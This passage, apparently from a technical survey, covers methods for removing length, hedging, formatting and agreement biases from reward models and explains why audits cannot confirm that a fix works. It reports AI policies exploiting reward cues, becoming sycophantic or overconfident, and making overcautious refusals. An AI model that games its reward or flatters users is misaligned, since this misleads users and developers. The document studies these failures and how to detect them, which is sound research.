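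Shinoda and colleagues compared this correction with two others on RM-Bench. The table gives the cue weight of style, calculated from their Easy and Hard accuracies. The length penalty was 0.001 points per character, and CIRM is their own method.

| Correction | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Length penalty | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Fitted length trend | 0.06 | −0.50 |
| CIRM | 0.96 | 1.06 |

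The fitted trend reversed FsfairX's cue weight but almost exactly canceled GRM's, although the two reward models had started with the same weight. On RewardBench, however, the same correction helped FsfairX. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.0% when the better answer was shorter and fell only from 95.1% to 93.5% when it was longer. A good result on one set of answers therefore does not guarantee a good result on another.

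### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues change the reward model's internal activations instead of its scores. Let h be the list of numbers that represents an answer just before the final layer. They take matched pairs, such as a verbose and a concise version of the same correct solution, and subtract the average h of the concise versions from that of the verbose ones. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p. The correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

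h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets the strength and is usually 1. If the final layer is linear, with weights w, the new score is

r′ = r − α(w · p)(p · h).

The factor w · p is positive if the reward model rewards the cue and negative if it penalizes it, so the same formula corrects both biases. Suppose p · h is 2.0 for a verbose answer and 0.5 for a concise one, and a reward model that penalizes verbosity has w · p = −0.4. The correction adds 0.8 to the verbose answer's score and 0.2 to the concise one's, so the verbose answer gains 0.6 points relative to the concise one. If w · p were +0.4, it would lose 0.6 points instead. At α = 1, the average score gap in the pairs that defined p becomes exactly zero.

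On RewardBench 2, the correction cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, which had favored longer answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalized padded math solutions, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. A similar correction for hedging worked even better. Afterward, every reward model preferred blunt answers on questions it could rank correctly and hedged answers on those it could not.

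A full-strength correction (α = 1) sometimes removes useful information along with the bias. This happened to Skywork-Llama-8B when the correction was applied to stated confidence, and the correlation between the model's preferred confidence level and its correctness fell from 0.35 to 0.13. The same setting raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. With α = 0.5, no model got worse.

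The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the hedging correction left it unchanged. Fein and colleagues count any loss under 5 points as acceptable, which is lenient when the top five models are only about 5 points apart. Among answers to the same prompt, the length correction reduced the average size of the length–score correlation from 0.10 to 0.04, a better result than Huang and colleagues got with their pooled trend. For these open-ended prompts, though, Fein and colleagues had to build a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from math problems.

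The method fails to correct a bias toward agreeing with the user because a single direction can't separate cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues also consider a preference for a particular language model's style too complex for the method.

### Fixing selected neurons at their typical values

Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, changes the activity of individual neurons throughout the reward model. For each of the five cues they count, such as length and bold type, they find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with the cue. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, they replace each of these neurons' activity with its median over 500 examples. This is meant to estimate the scores the answers would get if they all had the same amount of each cue. CIRM reverses FsfairX's ranking of the two answers about autumn leaves.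 The true answer now scores −3.0625 and the false one −3.1250.

The paper emphasizes that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off, in which accuracy falls where style favors the better answer. The RM-Bench figures suggest that this is simply because CIRM barely changes how much weight the reward models give to style. It edits 1.7% of GRM's neurons and under 0.1% of FsfairX's. When FsfairX chose training pairs for a Llama policy, it preferred the longer answer 63.2% of the time without the edit and 63.4% with it. The policy's length-adjusted win rate still rose from 37.8% to 39.5% with the edit, but reduced length bias can't be the reason.

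Choosing neurons by correlation can also select useful ones. A neuron that responds to thorough explanations will be more active for long answers, so holding its value constant may remove a sign of quality.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

*BiasReducer*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues, leaves the activations alone and edits only the weights of the final layer:

w′ = w − λ [(w · C) / (C · C)] C.

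Here C is the direction in which activations vary with a cue across ordinary training answers. For a single direction, this changes the scores exactly as the projection of Fein and colleagues does, with λ in place of α. The two methods differ in how they find the direction, set the strength and decide which cues to correct.

To find C, the researchers first train a detector for each cue. The length detector, for example, must track differences in word count and respond in the right direction when a rewrite lengthens or shortens an answer. They then choose the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, the method ranks the cues by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the top few edits. This step needs no labels, and 100 examples reproduced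 the full dataset's selection in 89% of trials. But scores may vary with length because length matters in that dataset, and the method can't rule this out from unlabeled answers.

Average accuracy across five reward models rose by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. In nearly all of these comparisons, the cue favors the wrong or rejected answer, so these gains alone can't rule out overcorrection.

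Policy training gives more direct evidence. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small language models with GRPO, using the reward model that the edits had improved most. Claude Sonnet 5 judged their answers.

| Policy and reward | Words | Quality (1–10) | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 274 | 4.24 | 0.06 |
| Original reward | 331 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| Edited reward | 285 | 4.53 | 0.04 |
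| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 301 | 3.85 | 0.06 |
| Original reward | 318 | 4.02 | 0.11 |
| Edited reward | 291 | 4.01 | 0.03 |

The edits prevented most or all of the growth in length without lowering quality. Sycophancy also fell, even though linear corrections for agreement failed. These results may be consistent, because a lower sycophancy score doesn't show that the policies still agreed with users who were right.

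### Scores built from written criteria

Gaebler and colleagues replace the usual reward model with a weighted sum of grades:

r(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + …

Each s is the grade an AI judge gives the answer on one written criterion, such as whether it overstates certainty. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, and kept 89 that mattered for their experiments. They then fitted the weights to an AI rater's rankings of whole answers.

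A developer can read these weights and change them. The researchers found the positive weight on sycophancy in Gemma's rankings, mentioned earlier, by reading the weights. They made it negative, selected the highest-scoring answers and fine-tuned the model on those. To test the result, they had the model rate the same text once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties considerably reduced the difference between the two ratings, including for kinds of text that were not in the training data. A developer can also fix the signs in advance, so that the rankings determine how much a fault lowers the score but can never make it raise the score.

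If no criterion measures a cue, the reward model can't weight it directly. The researchers showed this by altering preference labels to favor job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while policies trained with criteria-based rewards hardly changed. No criterion recorded which gender a recommendation favored, so the altered labels had little effect on the weights. Bold type could still affect the reward through the grades, for instance if the judge graded formatted answers higher for clarity.

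This flexibility requires an AI judge to grade each answer on dozens of criteria. For sycophancy, the judge also needs new answers to a prompt without the user's opinion. The developer can't directly control any behavior missing from the list. The experiments selected from fixed sets of answers, so they don't show how well such a reward works in reinforcement learning.

### Overcorrection

Several of these methods aim for zero correlation between the score and the cue, which can introduce a bias into a reward model that gives the cue no weight. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly and ignores bold type, but better answers tend to have more bold type, with a correlation of 0.4. The scores then have the same correlation with bold type. To remove it, a correction has to subtract 0.4 standard deviations from the score for each standard deviation of bold type. Of two answers that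 differ only in bold type, the one with more now scores lower. The correlation between score and quality also falls from 1 to 0.92.

This problem affects *ODIN*, the unconditional penalty, FiMi-RM, the fitted length trend, and *BiasReducer* at λ = 1. Bold type makes no difference to this reward model's scores in matched pairs, so w · p is zero and the projection of Fein and colleagues would not change the model.

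Zhao and colleagues reply that a loss of accuracy can be a good sign. A model that ranked answers by length alone would be right on every pair in which the chosen answer was longer, so its accuracy on those pairs should fall once it stops using the shortcut. But accuracy would also fall if the model had stopped rewarding a real advantage of longer answers. Zhao and colleagues concede that human preferences may depend partly on length.

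Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the correction depend on the prompt. They keep both a quality head and a length head, and add a third that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) ℓ(x, y).

If a longer answer leads by 1 point on the length head, it might keep 0.8 points of that lead when the prompt asks for a full explanation and 0.1 when it asks a simple factual question. Even with the third head, scoring takes only 0.75% longer than with an ordinary reward model.

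The table shows their results on WebGPT. Fein and colleagues cite this study as evidence that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect.

| Training method | Accuracy | Length–score correlation | Failures, length-neutral pairs | Failures, length-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| *ODIN* | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
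| Prompt-dependent | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The prompt-dependent model had the correlation closest to zero and the highest accuracy, so it could use length on some prompts without favoring longer answers overall. The failure rates are weaker evidence than they look, because Bu and colleagues divided the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers rather than by reading the prompts. Some of the extra failures on length-sensitive pairs may therefore come from losing the shortcut that Zhao and colleagues describe. After PPO training, with GPT-4o as the judge, the prompt-dependent policy won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%. Its answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens against 261.

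The head that reads the prompt learns from the same labels as the rest of the model. If raters reward padding on legal questions, the head will learn that length matters for those questions. Labels from careful raters would help distinguish a real need for detail from a bias that varies by topic.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Cues tested |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads (*ODIN*) | Training; a count of the cue | Length |
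| Prompt-dependent heads (Bu and colleagues) | Training; a count of the cue | Length |
| Independence penalty (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) | Training; answers sorted by cue | Length, a phrase of agreement, review topics, demographic terms |
| Fitted curve (Zhao and colleagues) | Training; a small second network | Length |
| Fitted trend (Huang and colleagues) | Scored answers | Length, Markdown |
| Removed direction (Fein and colleagues) | Matched pairs; access to activations | Length, hedging, stated confidence, option order; fails for agreement |
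| Fixed neurons (Shinoda and colleagues) | 500 preference pairs; access to activations | Length, paragraphs, repeated words, exclamation marks, bold type |
| Edited final layer (Liu, Miao and colleagues) | Preference pairs and rewrites once, then unlabeled answers; access to activations and final-layer weights | Length, formatting, confidence, hedging, agreement, emojis |
| Written criteria (Gaebler and colleagues) | A list of criteria; an AI judge for every answer | Agreement, gender stereotypes |

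A developer who can see only the scores of a finished reward model has to use a fitted trend or a simple penalty. If the developer can also access the activations, removing a direction is a better first choice for length or hedging, because it works from matched pairs and its strength is easy to adjust. The developer can lower α until the remaining cue weight matches that of careful raters. Correcting a bias toward agreeing with the user probably requires either new training data or a criterion that compares answers with and without the user's opinion. With any of these methods, Lamparth and colleagues warn, suppressing one cue can push training toward other cues correlated with it.

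## Checking a fix after optimisation

A corrected reward model can pass its audit and still train a worse policy. The audit uses a fixed set of answers, but training changes which answers the policy writes, and a correction that works on the audited answers may not work on the new ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues work out what an audit can establish about a fix. The title refers to one kind of failure, in which one cue is removed from the reward and the policy learns to exploit another.

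Checking for the same cue that was corrected is also partly circular. If a developer fits a length trend to the scores of 5,000 answers and subtracts it, those scores will have almost no length trend left, regardless of how well the correction works on other answers.

### Possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues train two policies from the same model with the same settings, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, and compare them. The outcome depends on whether true quality changed and whether any incidental cue other than the targeted one changed.

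| True quality | Other cues unchanged | Another cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Success with side effects is easy to mistake for success. If a length correction makes answers more useful overall but also more flattering, quality ratings go up and the developer may never check for flattery. "No effect" means that quality and the other cues didn't change. The answers may still be much shorter, which a developer who pays for every token might welcome.

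### Why audit scores can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on audit data alone can reliably predict whether a fix will succeed, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. They change only the starting model and keep the reward model, the fix and the audit data the same. Every audit score then stays the same, so if the outcomes differ, no audit score could have predicted the difference.

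Their example has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, the true reward is quality alone, and the fix subtracts length. The features are uncorrelated in the audit data but may be correlated in a starting model's answers. Under ideal training with a KL penalty of weight β, each feature's average rises by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. The table adapts the example, with β = 1 and each feature starting with mean 0 and variance 1.

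| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence, original → corrected reward | Average quality, original → corrected reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.2 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

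In the last row, the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length also raises quality, and the fix removes that gain. In the first row, longer answers tend to be worse, and the fix raises quality.

In the original proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, so the fix lowers confidence. The paper's definitions count a change in either direction as a "side effect", so a length correction that also reduced overconfidence would have one. A developer should therefore check the direction of a change before treating it as a fault.

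The proof doesn't apply if the audit data come from the starting model. The auditor can then weight each answer by e^(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. This works poorly when training favors answers that the starting model rarely produces. If a kind of answer appears once in 10,000 samples, an audit of 1,000 answers will probably contain none.

The proof also shows only that audit scores can fail, not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues report that *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimized a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. An audit can therefore help discard bad reward models, but it doesn't reliably show that a model is good.

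### A length penalty in training

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a penalty for length:

reward = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

The experiment used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. Every policy was trained for 600 steps and then tested on new prompts. For TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right. The AUC measures how well that probability separates right answers from wrong ones.

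| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones after the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

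The penalty shortened the answers as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy, but the strongest penalty also made the policy less accurate on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Training without a penalty had neither of these effects, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success. The policy's willingness to give in to an objecting user showed no clear trend.

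Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They suggest that hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty discourages it, and that reward models already prefer answers without it. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the policy's reward came to depend more on confidence. Ordinary prompts also rarely ask for a probability, so the reward could have affected the stated numbers only indirectly.

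Overconfidence, measured as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from a fall in accuracy. The reason for the fall is less clear. More refusals would also lower accuracy, and the researchers did not count them, although they consider an increase unlikely.

The penalty was also strong. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by 8 points, while this reward model scored better answers an average of 9.15 points higher than worse ones in JudgeBiasBench. There was little length bias to correct, since training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, though a 256-token cutoff during training limited how much they could grow. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about excessive penalties than about corrections that aim for a cue weight of zero. With λ = 4, length fell clearly, but the changes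 in accuracy and confidence were within or near the range expected by chance.

Even the large effect is measured imprecisely. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8 and 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. The intervals don't overlap, but the width of the first suggests that some seeds did much worse than others. The experiment also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

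Other results suggest that side effects depend on the setup. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three larger models with PPO. The models' win rates still declined late in training, and the researchers noticed overcautious refusals but did not measure whether the penalty had made them more common. *BiasReducer*'s edited reward models shortened answers and reduced sycophancy without lowering judged quality, but that test did not include factual accuracy or calibration, where the damage appeared here.

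### Published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections: Huang and colleagues' method, which fits a trend, and Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a direction. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and used five reward models to pick the best one, with and without each correction.

On AlpacaEval, correcting scores with the fitted trend cut the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the correlation within prompts, followed by the length-adjusted win rate of the corrected model's picks against the original model's.

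| Reward model | Original correlation | With fitted trend | Win rate | With direction removed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | 50.4% | +0.01 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% | −0.01 | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% | +0.09 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% | +0.03 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% | +0.04 | 51.8% |

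With the fitted trend, all four newer reward models ended up favoring shorter answers. This is probably because the pooled trend also reflects differences between prompts, as in the earlier example of the essay and the short-answer question.

On GSM8K the same method had the opposite effect. The correlations of the four newer models rose from close to zero to between +0.07 and +0.15. Hard problems probably get longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted trend slopes downward and removing it gives long answers a bonus. After the correction, AllenAI's model picked a correct solution 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%. The effect of a fix can therefore depend on the audit data used to build it, so a developer should fit it on at least two different sets and compare the results.

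Removing a direction improved the win rate for four of the five reward models and raised DeBERTa's GSM8K accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%. The fitted trend improved the win rate for two models and made no clear difference for a third. It might have done better with tuning, since the researchers used one setting throughout. Three of the researchers had helped develop the competing method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

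Even the correlation within prompts predicted the win rate poorly. Removing a direction brought AllenAI's correlation almost to zero but produced the lowest win rate in the table. The fitted trend gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the table's strongest preference for short answers, yet its win rate rose. The win rate is also incompletely adjusted for length. In an earlier study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, instructing one model to write longer or shorter answers moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

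### What published studies measure

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works that propose or test ways to remove bias from preference learning, and found that none reported enough to show that a fix worked without side effects. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Two of those five are the corrections just described, and the evidence that they failed comes from the new test, not the original papers. Twelve others reported better results from the policy or from best-of-N but did not track a full set of other cues. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on the policy's quality.

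Many of the 30 fixes may work well despite these counts, because the standard is demanding: it requires evidence that every other incidental cue stayed the same. But none of the surveyed works measured confidence after optimisation, although a length correction is likely to affect it.

### A checking procedure

The following procedure builds on the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues. It assumes that the fix has already passed the usual audit.

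1. **Write down the cues to track.** Include length, confidence and agreement even if the fix targets something else, and add formatting and refusals.
2. **Choose two starting models from different families.** The proof shows that the same fix can help one model and harm another.
3. **Run best-of-N with the original and corrected reward models.** Both should choose from the same answers, so that any difference comes from the fix.
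4. **Train briefly with each reward.** Keep the prompts, KL penalty and number of steps the same, and use several seeds.
5. **Measure each cue and accuracy** in the starting model, the policy trained on the original reward and the policy trained on the corrected one.

Best-of-N takes little compute, but it can select only from answers the starting model writes. A habit that appears in one answer in 1,000 will turn up among 64 samples for only about 6% of prompts. Training can make such a habit common, so a fix that passes the third step still needs to go through the fourth. With two starting models, two rewards and four seeds, the fourth step takes 16 short runs.

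A developer who trains directly on preference pairs has no separate reward model to use for best-of-N sampling. They can still compare the policies before and after the fix, because this requires only the policies' answers.

| Measure | How to test it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Count tokens on new prompts, including some that need detail | Answers to detailed requests lose content |
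| Confidence | Ask factual questions and request a probability; also count hedges | Confidence rises without accuracy, or the AUC falls |
| Agreement | State a right or wrong opinion in the prompt | More agreement with wrong users, or less with right ones |
| Accuracy | Use both open-ended and multiple-choice questions | Either one falls |

Agreement is worth checking partly because it can be tied to length. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement, although no such effect appeared in the GRPO experiment, which tested agreement differently.

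An auditor can't list every cue in advance. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) found that the Skywork reward model used in the GRPO experiment rewarded triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from officials. Automatic searches like this one can extend the list, and reading a random sample of the trained policy's answers may reveal other cues. A clean result still applies only to the cues someone checked.

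#### Reading the results

Small differences will appear by chance. A common rule is to count a change only if it exceeds about twice its standard error, with variation between seeds included in that error. Even then, checking five independent measures gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, so a single surprising change is a reason to run more seeds before rejecting the fix.

If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with the fix at partial strength. Suppose accuracy is 60% without the fix, 64% at half strength and 57% at full strength. Then full strength is too strong, but half strength is better than no fix. If every strength lowers accuracy, the fix is probably removing something useful. In the overcorrection row of the earlier example, average quality falls steadily from 1.5 to 1.0 as the fix gets stronger.

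A fix can also shrink the spread of the scores without changing any ranking, so the spread needs checking too. Under a KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty coefficient β. The fix may then seem to reduce the effect of every cue simply because the policy stayed closer to the starting model. The developer can report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the fix, and rescale the corrected scores to match. Standard GRPO largely avoids this problem because it divides each answer's centred score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group.

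Whoever judges quality should not rely on the reward model or its grading instructions. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a weak AI judge graded answers against written criteria during training. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met, a stronger panel of judges rejected 39% early in training and 65% later. Questions with known answers, where available, avoid this problem.

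A short run can also miss failures that develop slowly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes how continued training can push a policy toward repetition or excessive caution, and offers a diagnostic for deciding when to stop training. If a fix passes the short test, the developer can repeat the same measurements at regular intervals during the full training run and keep earlier versions of the policy to return to.
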